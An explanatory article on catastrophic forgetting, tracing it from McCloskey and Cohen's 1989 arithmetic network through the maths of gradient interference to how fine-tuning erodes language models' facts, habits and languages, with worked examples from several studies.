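# Catastrophic forgetting in language models: facts, reasoning, dialogue, languages and safety

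## Catastrophic forgetting and how language models are trained

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add. A neural network turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers called weights, and training changes the weights until the outputs are correct. McCloskey and Cohen trained their network on sums containing a one, such as 1+3, until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it on sums containing a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of research, reports that accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of training on the new ones, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth.

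Catastrophic forgetting, also called catastrophic interference, happens when further training on something else causes a network to lose much of an ability it had. It matters for language models, the large networks behind chatbots, because developers train them in several rounds, and a later round can damage abilities learned in an earlier one.

The term "catastrophic forgetting" alone indicates little about the size of a loss, because its use has shifted over the years. McCloskey and Cohen used "catastrophic" to distinguish the collapse they saw from ordinary interference, which people also show. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, which French describes, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal"), then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first pairs faded gradually. Papers on language models use the term more loosely.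 *CapTrack* (2026), a framework for measuring forgetting after training, counts any degradation of earlier knowledge during training on new data, while *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey by Chen, Sun and colleagues, describes a sharp decline on earlier tasks.

### The first experiments

McCloskey and Cohen's network was tiny by present standards. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, describe 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units, with every unit connected to every unit in the next layer, which makes 2,600 connections. Twelve input units encoded each of the two digits and four encoded the operation. Three neighbouring units represented each digit, so 1 and 2 shared two units. The old set held 17 sums (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9), and the new set held the 17 corresponding sums with a two. An answer counted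 as correct if the network's output was closer to the pattern for the right number than to any other.

After one pass through the twos, the network's score on the ones fell to 57%, and after a second pass it fell to 30%. Hetherington and Seidenberg built the same network and got a similar result, with the average number of correct answers dropping from 16 out of 16 to 8.6 after one pass and 2.8 after five.

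A year later, Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the problem in a different task, recognising previously studied items. His networks studied items one after another and rapidly forgot well-learned ones as new ones came in. As learning went on, they also got no better, and sometimes got worse, at telling studied items from unfamiliar ones, although one would expect more study to help. Ratcliff tried several variants, including a network that started with some knowledge, but none solved either problem.

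Hetherington and Seidenberg did not dispute the collapse, but they blamed the training schedule. McCloskey and Cohen had trained on one block of sums and then on another, with no return to the first. Children who move on to the twos go on meeting the ones. And when McCloskey and Cohen drew sums at random from the whole set, their network learned all of them. So the network had room for both kinds of sum, and the trouble lay in the order of training. (Hetherington and Seidenberg also found that the network relearned the lost sums faster than it learned comparable new ones, an early sign that a lost ability may not be wholly erased.)

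A second reason for optimism came from McRae and Hetherington (1993), who, French reports, eliminated catastrophic interference by first training a network on a random sample from a highly regular domain. New items from such a domain resemble what the network already handles, so they disturb it less. In contrast, Ratcliff found that prior learning did not help, though on a different task. Modern language models are a severe test of the idea because they have had far more prior training, on a far richer domain, than either study could provide.

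### Why new training damages old abilities

A network stores what it learns in shared weights. In McCloskey and Cohen's coding, the sums 1+3 and 2+3 share five of their six active digit units but have different answers. Any change that training on 2+3 makes to the connections leading out of those five units also affects 1+3. French calls this sharing the root of the problem, but it also lets a network generalise to inputs it was not trained on.

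The mathematics is short. Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights together. A loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on some body of data, so there is a loss on the old data, $L_{\text{old}}(\theta)$, and a loss on the new data, $L_{\text{new}}(\theta)$. Gradient descent, the standard method of training, works out the direction in which the loss rises most steeply and takes a small step the opposite way:

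$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The old data appear nowhere in the rule. For a small step, the effect on the old loss is roughly

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta)$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and the old loss falls along with the new one. This is called backward transfer. If they point in opposing directions, the old loss rises while the new loss falls, which is forgetting. A network that has learned the old data thoroughly is close to a minimum of $L_{\text{old}}$, where its gradient is near zero and the formula predicts almost no change. But moving away from a minimum can only leave the old loss level or raise it, and small increases add up over many steps.

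A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, can show the effect. Suppose the old data require $a = 1$, with loss $(a-1)^2$, and the new data require $a + b = 3$, with loss $(a+b-3)^2$. After training on the old data, the model has $a = 1$, $b = 0$, where the old loss is 0 and the new loss is 4. Gradient descent on the new loss then raises both weights equally and stops at $a = 2$, $b = 1$, where the new loss is 0 but the old loss has risen to 1. Setting $a = 1$, $b = 2$ would have satisfied both requirements, but the new loss is 0 at both points, so training on it does not favour the one that keeps the old ability.

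Chen and colleagues describe the goal of continual learning, the study of training on a succession of tasks, as minimising the sum of the losses over all tasks. Plain fine-tuning minimises only the loss on the newest task. The standard remedies reintroduce the losses on earlier tasks in some form. Rehearsal mixes old examples into the new data, regularisation penalises changes to weights that earlier tasks depend on, and architectural methods give the new task its own parameters.

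How much a training step damages earlier learning depends on the step's size and the shape of the loss landscape. French describes "weight cliffs", where even a small change to the weights radically disrupts earlier learning. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives a bound on how much forgetting a single step can cause. With a constant learning rate, the bound is largest when the loss on the new data is high, which is typically early in fine-tuning.

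Shared weights make forgetting possible but not inevitable. In *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer*, Ruiz-Garcia (2021) returned to the ones and twos sums with a 16-parameter network that adds binary numbers column by column, carrying as it goes. He trained it for 2,000 steps on the ones and then 2,000 on the twos, and the loss on the ones kept falling throughout. Both sets of sums call for the same rule in this network, so practice on one improves the other. He argues that McCloskey and Cohen's network was memorising answers. This is a special case, because Ruiz-Garcia built the column-by-column procedure into the design and left only its entries to be learned. Nobody can write down a comparable procedure for language in general.

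Any learning system faces a trade-off between stability, which is keeping what it learned before, and plasticity, which is being able to learn something new. A lookup table is perfectly stable, since a new entry leaves the others alone, but it cannot generalise. A network with a high learning rate is very plastic but may keep little. Lowering the learning rate makes the network more stable but its learning slower or weaker, so a report that some method "reduces forgetting" means little without knowing how well the model learned the new material.

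### The stages of a language model's training

The argument about blocked and mixed schedules also applies to language models, at a much larger scale. Their training begins with something like the mixed schedule and continues as a series of blocks.

In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a vast body of text. The loss, in the notation of Chen and colleagues, is

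$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

In words, it is the average, over a sequence of $T$ tokens, of how improbable each token was under the model, given the tokens before it. The model learns grammar, facts about the world and the rudiments of many skills from this training. Later batches of text could overwrite something the model learned early from a passage that never recurs, but developers usually mix their sources, which works as a kind of rehearsal.

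Continued pre-training trains a model on new text, such as code, medical papers or another language, using the same loss as the original pre-training. Developers choose it because training from scratch costs too much. It could overwrite the model's general knowledge and its competence in any language that the new text leaves out.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. The loss has the same form as before but is computed only on the answer, so the model learns to make answer $y$ probable given prompt $x$. SFT turns a pre-trained model, which only continues text, into one that follows instructions. It could overwrite facts and skills that the example answers don't use, as well as a style of reply learned in an earlier round of SFT.

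Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the model's log-probability for the preferred answer relative to that for the rejected one. The usual loss compares both log-probabilities with those from a frozen copy of the starting model, which discourages the model from drifting far from that copy, but only on the training prompts. DPO could overwrite a sound way of answering if it resembles the rejected answers. For example, a model could stop giving full derivations if the raters preferred short answers.

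In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. The reward may come from a second model trained on human preferences, or from checking whether the answer is correct. Proximal policy optimisation, a widely used RL method, limits how far any one update can change the probability of an answer. This makes each step safer, but a long run has many steps, so RL could still overwrite anything the reward doesn't measure.

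SFT, DPO and RL make up post-training. Training often continues after release, when a company or a hobbyist fine-tunes the finished model on their own data. They rarely have the original training data, so they can't easily rehearse the old material.

Many of them use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which stores the update separately from the original weights. Ordinary fine-tuning alters a weight matrix $W$ directly. LoRA leaves $W$ fixed and learns two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, so the layer computes with $W + BA$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix $W$ holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096, for a total of 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Because $W$ never changes, removing the addition restores the old model exactly. While the addition is in place, however, it acts on every prompt, including those unrelated to the new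 task, so the model can still lose any of its abilities.

### Four things that are not catastrophic forgetting

People say that a chatbot "forgot" something in several other situations, and the causes are different.

The problem most commonly mistaken for catastrophic forgetting occurs in long conversations. A model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, and text that has dropped out of the window is no longer part of the input. The model's weights have not changed. Pasting the missing text back in fixes the problem, but it would not help a model that had lost the ability to use that text.

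Knowledge can also go out of date without being forgotten. A model that names last year's office-holder is repeating the answer it learned, which is no longer correct. The obvious way to update the model is to train it further, which risks causing forgetting.

Deliberate unlearning most closely resembles catastrophic forgetting, because it also changes the model's weights and removes an ability. Developers may want a model to lose private data or dangerous know-how, and they choose a training objective to remove it, whereas catastrophic forgetting is unintended. An unlearning procedure can still cause catastrophic forgetting if it removes related knowledge along with its target.

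Finally, a model may never have learned the fact. A wrong answer after fine-tuning is evidence of forgetting only if the same model answered correctly before, so a study needs to test the model both before and after fine-tuning.

### Five forms of loss

Early networks had only one task at a time to forget, while a language model holds many abilities in the same weights. *CapTrack* notes that most earlier studies looked mainly at stored knowledge and tested only a small fraction of what people use these models for. Forgetting in language models takes five broad forms.

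- Facts: the model gives a false answer to a question it used to get right.
- Reasoning: it fails at problems it could once solve in several steps, or its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before the final answer, gets worse.
- Dialogue: it follows instructions less exactly, loses consistency from one turn to the next, or replies in a poorer manner.
- Languages: it handles some languages less well after specialising in another language or subject.
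- Safety: it complies with harmful requests that it used to refuse.

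## How forgetting in a language model differs from forgetting in an image classifier

Much of what researchers know about catastrophic forgetting comes from studying image classifiers, which choose one label for each picture from a fixed list. The usual way of measuring forgetting and many of the remedies also come from that work. Language models produce text instead of labels, which makes forgetting harder to define and to notice.

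### The classical experiment

To measure forgetting in an image classifier, a researcher divides labelled pictures into groups of classes, trains a network on one group at a time, and retests it on all the earlier groups after each round. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) did this in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their network learned five tasks in order, telling 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on up to 8 from 9. They also ran a harder version on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, with ten tasks of ten classes each.

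The standard measure of forgetting is the best accuracy the network ever had on a task minus its accuracy now. Let $A_j(l)$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after the network has trained on tasks 1 to $l$. Once it has trained on task $k$, its forgetting of an earlier task $j$ is

$$\max_{j \le l < k} A_j(l) \; - \; A_j(k)$$

Suppose a network scores 0.7 on the first task straight after learning it, 0.8 after the second task, 0.6 after the third and 0.5 after the fourth. Its forgetting of the first task is its highest score minus its final score, 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. An older measure uses the score straight after learning instead of the highest, so it gives 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 and leaves out the backward transfer during the second task. Averaging forgetting over all the earlier tasks gives one figure for the whole run.

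A low forgetting score may only mean that the network learned little, so Chaudhry and colleagues paired it with a second measure, intransigence. This is how far the network's accuracy on the newest task, after training in sequence, falls below that of a reference network trained on all the data together. In one comparison on MNIST, a version of elastic weight consolidation, a regularisation method, cut forgetting from 0.62 to 0.08, largely because the network failed to learn the new digits. Intransigence rose from 0.29 to 0.77.

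The results also depend on how the researcher arranges the network's output layer, or "head". In one arrangement, each task has its own head and the network receives the task's identity at test time, so when shown a 3 it only has to choose between 2 and 3. In the other, all ten digits share a single head and the network doesn't receive the task's identity. The pictures and their order were the same in both cases. With separate heads, a network with no protection against forgetting had an average accuracy of 90.3% after all five tasks and a forgetting score of 0.12. With one shared head, its accuracy was 38.0% and its forgetting score was 0.62.

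### What changes with a language model

A language model uses the same output layer for every task. Whether it is translating a sentence, answering a history question or refusing a request, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step. In the traditional definition of continual learning, as Chen and colleagues set it out, each task has its own set of labels and its own distribution of inputs. A language model's tasks share one vocabulary, and the model has to infer from the prompt which round of training is relevant. In this respect it resembles an image classifier with a single head shared by all tasks, which is a harder arrangement than a separate head for each task.

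Pre-training also has no list of tasks, which the classical measure needs because it compares a model's earlier accuracy on task 1 with its current accuracy on that task. For a language model, researchers choose benchmarks to represent everything the model could do before. They miss any loss outside those benchmarks, so the choice matters. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports a classical-style experiment on four language models, using sequences of text-generation tasks, classification tasks, or both. Forgetting occurred throughout, but the amount varied considerably with the type of task, the stage of training and the model.

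Sharing one vocabulary between old and new tasks creates a route to forgetting of its own. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced it to the way a model learns to predict tokens. Each token $t$ has an output vector $w_t$, and the model scores the token by comparing this vector with $h$, its internal summary of the text so far. The gradient of the loss for that vector is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = (p_t - \mathbf{1}[t=y])\,h$$

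where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to token $t$, and the second term is 1 if $t$ was the correct next token and 0 otherwise. A correct token's vector moves towards $h$. Every other token's vector moves away from it, usually by a very small amount. If the new data never contain a certain token, its vector only ever gets pushed away. These pushes are tiny but consistent, and Adam, the optimiser in Han and colleagues' experiments, scales each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients. A weak but steady push can therefore produce a step of nearly full size.

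To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues trained six models on Korean text and froze one group of weights at a time. They counted forgetting as the rise in loss on English text and code. In five of the models, freezing the part of the output vectors with the smallest gradients removed between 31% and 51% of the forgetting, and the models learned Korean just as well. Freezing the same number of weights in the body of the network removed at most about 12%. (The sixth and smallest model collapsed at its normal learning rate but showed the same pattern at a lower one.)

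Training a shared-head classifier on new classes also lowers the scores of its old labels. While the network is learning the digits 8 and 9, the correct answer is never 3, so every training step pushes the score for 3 down. But all the old labels are missing at once in a classifier, whereas most of a language model's tokens may well appear in the new text, so the damage depends on which tokens are missing. Han and colleagues measured this by the share of positions in the old text where the correct token was rare in the new text. For a model with 410 million parameters, the share was 34% and the loss on old text rose by 0.043 when the new text was mathematics. The figures were 56% and 0.080 for code, and 63% and 0.657 for Korean. Forgetting increased with the share, but it was about eight times as large for Korean as for code while the share was only seven points higher, so missing tokens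 can't be the whole explanation. And when the new data were English instructions, freezing all the output vectors removed less than 3% of the forgetting in the two models that keep their input and output vectors separate.

Classical experiments have an easy remedy that language models usually lack. *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017) notes that developers often avoid the problem by storing their training examples and retraining on them. Sometimes very few are enough. When Chaudhry and colleagues kept ten pictures of each old digit, about 0.2% of the data, the average accuracy of their unprotected shared-head network rose from 38.0% to 73.7%. On CIFAR-100, however, the same kind of network needed 40% of the old pictures to match networks specially protected against forgetting.

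People who fine-tune a language model without its pre-training data can mix in similar public text, but they can only guess what the original contained. Not having the original data also makes forgetting harder to measure. Han and colleagues could test only two families of open models on samples of their pre-training text, and had to use substitutes for the other models.

A test set for "cat" contains many pictures that all test the same ability, so it makes sense to average over them. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that averaging doesn't make sense for knowledge, because remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another. If a model loses fifty facts and picks up fifty different ones, its average score is unchanged, but anyone who relied on the lost fifty is worse off. The contrast with images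 is a matter of degree, since recognising otters doesn't make up for forgetting beavers either. But a researcher can report accuracy for otters and beavers separately, with many pictures of each, whereas a test may have only one question about a given fact.

Forgetting is also harder to notice in a language model. A digit classifier that can no longer recognise a 3 outputs some other digit, and anyone who can see the picture can see the mistake. A language model that has lost a fact generally still writes a grammatical and confident sentence, which is why researchers studying factual forgetting use the term hallucination. A person who asked because they didn't know the answer can't tell from the sentence that it is wrong.

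Free text makes scoring less reliable too. Harmon and colleagues found that models specialised in programming might follow an answer about a US president with a block of code, sometimes with the answer inside the code. Others gave a number when the test required the letter of an option. A scoring program is likely to mark such replies wrong even if the model still knows the answer. An image classifier can't make this mistake, because its output is always a label from the list.

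Finally, a language model has behaviours that a classifier lacks, such as how long its replies are, when it declines to answer, how it formats text and which language it uses. Further training can change any of these without changing the model's accuracy. *CapTrack* points out that measuring accuracy alone was reasonable for early image models because developers optimised them for a single score. People use a language model for many things, and a change in these behaviours may matter more to them than a point or two of accuracy.

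### The hard case: image models that also resist forgetting

Most of the classical experiments started with random weights, whereas a language model is fine-tuned only after extensive pre-training. Comparing the two therefore mixes up the effect of language with the effect of pre-training. The obvious way to separate them is to study an image model that has also been pre-trained extensively.

Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, measured forgetting in models pretrained on ImageNet21k, a collection of about 14 million pictures in some 26,000 categories. They fine-tuned each model on five classes from the CIFAR-10 image collection (airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer) and then on the other five (dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). Their smallest vision transformer, an image model built much like a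 language model, had 5.7 million parameters and lost about 6.5% in accuracy on the first five classes. The largest, with 86.7 million parameters, lost less than half a percent.

Ramasesh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a small conventional network lost close to 40% on this kind of sequence. Storing old examples reduced that loss to 5%, and elastic weight consolidation reduced it to 20%. The largest pre-trained model did better than both of these without any remedy. It also lost only 1.8% per task on average, and 2.9% at worst, over a sequence of ten tasks from CIFAR-100. ResNets, an older design based on convolutions, also forgot less as they grew, so the effect was not limited to transformers.

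Those runs used separate heads, which makes the problem easier, so Ramasesh and colleagues repeated the test with one shared head. The labels stayed the same and the pictures changed. The network learned "aquatic mammal" from dolphins and then from whales, and "fruit or vegetable" from apples and then from oranges. Pre-training and size largely prevented forgetting here as well. This is still an easier test than the shared-head version of MNIST, because every label stays in use throughout.

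A pre-trained model also does better on the first task, which could have explained why it forgets less. To rule this out, Ramasesh and colleagues stopped fine-tuning their pre-trained ResNets early, when they matched the first-task accuracy of ResNets trained from scratch. The ResNets trained from scratch still lost much more of that accuracy when trained on the second task, and making them larger did not clearly help.

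A possible reason is how the networks represent classes. Ramasesh and colleagues measured the overlap between the representations of different classes, where a value near zero means almost unrelated. In a ResNet with 101 layers, the average overlap between classes from different tasks was 0.907 after training from scratch and 0.466 with pre-training. If the representations of two classes overlap less, a change made for one class should disturb the other less. This fits French's account of shared representations as the root cause of forgetting, and is similar to McRae and Hetherington's success with prior training in 1993. But the evidence is a correlation, and Ramasesh and colleagues offer it only as a partial explanation.

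Researchers disagree about whether size reduces forgetting in networks that haven't been pre-trained. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) reports that widening the layers reduces forgetting by a surprisingly large amount. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) describes evidence that the benefit of size disappears with longer training. Training length could explain part of the disagreement, since Ramasesh and colleagues trained their from-scratch networks for 15,000 steps on each task and their pre-trained ones for a few hundred.

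Resistance to forgetting extends beyond image models. Ramasesh and colleagues fine-tuned language models of 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters on film reviews and then, for much longer, on Wikipedia. Larger models reached a better combination of accuracy on both, but the improvement did not follow the regular curve the researchers had found for images. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) makes a similar claim for models that control robots, and concludes from earlier work on language models that pre-training reduces forgetting but does not eliminate it.

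The results so far concern abilities that a model gains in one round of fine-tuning and might lose in the next. Ramasesh and colleagues also retested their image models on the pre-training task, ImageNet21k, and got a very different result. The second round of measurements below followed fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, whose photographs resemble those in ImageNet21k, and the third followed fine-tuning on SVHN, whose photographs of house numbers are unlike them.

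| Model | Accuracy after pre-training | After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 | After fine-tuning on house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest ResNet (14.0M parameters) | 37.9% | 12.3% | 0.01% |
| Largest ResNet (62.6M) | 44.6% | 20.8% | 0.3% |
| Smallest vision transformer (5.7M) | 27.2% | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| Largest vision transformer (86.7M) | 47.7% | 43.0% | 30.2% |

Even the largest vision transformer lost more than a third of its original accuracy after training on house numbers, and every ResNet lost nearly all of it. Some of this loss may come from a mismatch between the old head and the layers beneath it, which changed when the models were fine-tuned with a new head. Either way, a model can retain one fine-tuning task while it learns another and still lose most of what it learned in pre-training.

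Language models face the same danger, and most of the abilities people want to keep in them come from pre-training. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that language models of every size tested could not improve on a new task without losing earlier abilities. When they reached high accuracy on a set of science questions, their scores on earlier benchmarks fell substantially.

Pre-training therefore seems to explain much of the apparent difference in how severely the two kinds of network forget. It makes a model forget less from one fine-tuning task to the next, but it also gives the model a broad range of abilities, with pictures or text, that fine-tuning can damage. Language mostly affects the form a loss takes, such as false statements in fluent prose or a change of habits. This division between the effects of pre-training and language is a judgement, since Ramasesh and colleagues' language test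 included only pre-trained models and can't show how a language model without pre-training would have fared.

### Counting losses question by question

If facts don't average out, a study should follow each question separately. Harmon and colleagues give a model the same multiple-choice questions before and after a stage of training and record whether each answer was right. A question that goes from right to wrong counts as forgetting, and one that goes from wrong to right counts as backward transfer. For $N$ questions, with $a_i$ equal to 1 for a right answer to question $i$ and 0 for a wrong one, the two shares are

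$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=1 \wedge a_i^{\text{post}}=0\} \qquad BT = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=0 \wedge a_i^{\text{post}}=1\}$$

A model's accuracy on a test of 100 questions with four options each might fall from 80% to 70% because 15 answers went from right to wrong and 5 went from wrong to right, while 65 stayed right and 15 stayed wrong. The 10-point drop is the net change, so it is smaller than the number of correct answers the model lost.

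Some of those changes will be luck, because a model that doesn't know an answer still gets some four-option questions right. Harmon and colleagues assume that the model either knows the answer or picks an option at random. With $k$ options, there is then one lucky guess for every $k-1$ wrong ones. Before training the model got 20% of the questions wrong, so about another 6.7% must have been lucky guesses. To estimate how many right answers turned wrong by chance, they multiply the share of lucky guesses before training by the share of wrong answers afterwards:

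$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a^{\text{post}}) = \frac{0.20}{3}\times 0.30 = 0.02$$

Here $\bar a$ is the accuracy over the whole test. The formula for gains by chance comes to the same 2%. Subtracting 2 points from each leaves a forgetting score of 13% and a backward transfer of 3%. The difference between them is still 10 points, so the correction changes how much movement the study reports but not the overall fall in accuracy. (Harmon and colleagues' own illustration has accuracy falling from 80% to 70% with a raw loss of 10%, which they say shrinks to about 6% after correction. Their formula gives 8%.)

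They also calculate how much the model could have forgotten. It got 80% right before training, but 6.7 points of that were luck, so it knew about 73%. It then lost 13 of those 73 points, nearly a fifth of what it knew, which is a good deal worse than a fall from 80% to 70% suggests.

The correction probably subtracts too little. It assumes that a question the model guessed right before training has the same 30% chance of a wrong answer afterwards as any other question. But a model that didn't know an answer before often won't know it afterwards either, and a guesser gets a four-option question wrong 75% of the time. Suppose the model in the example learned nothing new. Three-quarters of its 6.7% lucky guesses would turn wrong, adding 5 points of apparent forgetting, and a quarter of its 20% wrong answers would turn right, adding 5 points of apparent gain. The corrected loss would then be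 10 points rather than 13, and the corrected gain would be zero. Small gains on multiple-choice tests therefore deserve some suspicion. Harmon and colleagues also sampled the models' answers with some randomness, so even an unchanged model would answer some questions differently the second time.

They applied the method to nearly 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks covering close to 100 subject areas, and found that the amount of forgetting depended on the kind and scale of training. Their scores count wrong answers, whatever the cause. A model may still hold a fact but fail to produce it in response to the test's prompt, so Harmon and colleagues caution that a high forgetting score doesn't necessarily mean the fact is gone. Similarly, a score may rise because the model has become better at answering in the required format.

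### Measuring habits as well as knowledge

Tracking a model's answer to each question reveals losses that averages hide, but only for questions with a right answer. *CapTrack* gives an example of what this leaves out. After an 80-billion-parameter model, Qwen 3 Next, was trained on legal data, its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and by 0.7% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. A developer who checked only those two scores would have missed that the model's multilingual robustness fell by 16.4% and its verbosity by 4.3%.

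*CapTrack* defines forgetting as any systematic drift from the original model that harms its abilities, its default behaviour or how reliably it carries out a request. It sorts what it measures into three groups:

| Group | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| CAN | What the model can do with an ideal prompt | Knowledge, reasoning, coping with rephrased questions and other languages |
| WILL | What the model does by default | Declining harmful requests, attempting vague ones, length and layout of replies |
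| HOW | How reliably it carries out instructions | Keeping to a format, using tools, staying consistent over several turns, citing sources |

A language model can fail the same task for different reasons. A model that fails a maths problem may no longer be able to solve it, may have become more inclined to decline, or may have solved it but given the result in a form that the scoring program can't read. A single accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these failures, although a developer would need to fix them in different ways.

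The tests draw on 28 existing benchmarks, cut down to about 19,300 items. Another language model scores replies on 14 of the 52 metrics, because some qualities, such as whether a reply covers everything it should, have no automatic score. The researchers compared ten judge models to check whether the choice affected the results. The measured changes varied between judges with an average standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, well below the differences the researchers were looking for.

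*CapTrack* reports every result as a relative change from the original model:

$$\text{drift} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{\text{score before}}$$

If a model scored 50% on a test before training and 41.8% afterwards, it would have lost 8.2 percentage points but drifted by −16.4%. Using relative change puts measures as different as exam accuracy and reply length on one scale. *CapTrack* then classifies a relative fall of less than 1% as none, 1% to 5% as minor, 5% to 10% as moderate, 10% to 20% as major, and more than 20% as catastrophic. The legal model's multilingual loss was therefore major.

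These bands need care when the original score was very low or very high. A fall from 10% to 7.9%, about 2 percentage points, counts as catastrophic, while a 17-point fall from 90% to 73% counts only as major. A change in a model's habits is also not always a loss. Shorter replies may suit a law firm, for example, and *CapTrack* acknowledges that some of the drift it measures reflects a trade-off that depends on the use.

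*CapTrack* scores only stability and reports separately how well the models learned law or medicine, so the two sets of results need to be read together. It also uses averages, so Harmon and colleagues' objection applies here too. The legal model's net gain of 0.4% on MMLU-Pro could mean that it kept nearly all its right answers, or that it lost many of them and gained slightly more.

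## Factual knowledge: learning new facts makes a model wrong about old ones

Factual forgetting makes a model hallucinate about facts it used to state correctly. Other hallucinations come from gaps in pre-training, which gentler fine-tuning can't fill.

Fine-tuning data often contain facts that are new to the model, because whoever writes the example answers rarely checks which facts the model has already learned. Several researchers had suspected that training on such answers teaches a model to hallucinate. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a controlled experiment, and later studies have reused its design.

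### Sorting facts by how well the model knows them

Gekhman and colleagues used the pre-trained version of PaLM 2-S, a Google language model. They took their questions from EntityQuestions, a collection of short factual questions based on the Wikidata database, such as "Where is Paris located?" Before fine-tuning the model, they asked it each question 170 times to find out which ones it could already answer correctly.

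They used ten prompts per question, each starting with four randomly chosen question-answer pairs of the same kind as examples. For each prompt they recorded the model's greedy answer, produced by choosing the most probable token at every step, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They then sorted the facts into four categories using a scheme called SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge).

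| Category | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Any result | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

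The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, which could make a known fact look unknown. They checked 100 answers that didn't match and found that 90 were plainly wrong. The rest were paraphrases or were more or less specific than the reference. After fine-tuning, the models answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, so they can't have known many of those facts beforehand.

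For the main experiment, Gekhman and colleagues built several training sets of the same size but with different shares of Unknown facts. They trained the model on each set for 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which time it answered every training question correctly. They also recorded its accuracy at early stopping, the epoch where it did best on a separate set of questions, usually between the fifth and the tenth. No person, place or answer in the test questions appeared in the training data, so the model had to answer from what it had learned in pre-training. A lower score meant that it was using that knowledge less well.

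### Unknown facts do harm only once the model has learned them

The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At early stopping, it had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones, and removing the Unknown examples from the training data barely changed its test accuracy. After 50 epochs, a model trained with Unknown examples did much worse than one trained on the same data without them, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples.

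Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a linear regression on the results from every epoch and every training set:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Accuracy is a percentage, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and Unknown examples that the model has learned to answer. If half the training examples are known and half are Unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5, or about 40.6%. If it also learns the Unknown half, its accuracy should fall by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points, to 36.4%.

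The actual figures for this training set were 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% after 50 epochs. The equation's predictions are both about 2.4 points too low, but the predicted fall is almost exactly right. The equation can't show what caused the fall, because a model learns more Unknown facts the longer it trains, and long training might do harm by itself. The comparison with filtered data is better evidence of the cause, since 50 epochs on known facts alone did very little damage.

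Learning new facts also made the model worse at kinds of questions that weren't in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues had set aside seven relations, such as who founded or owns something. Test accuracy on these dropped by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 for the relations in the training data. Learning the locations of unfamiliar places could therefore make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

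The largest losses came from training sets made up of a single category.

| Facts in the training set | All test questions: early stopping → 50 epochs | HighlyKnown test questions: early stopping → 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |

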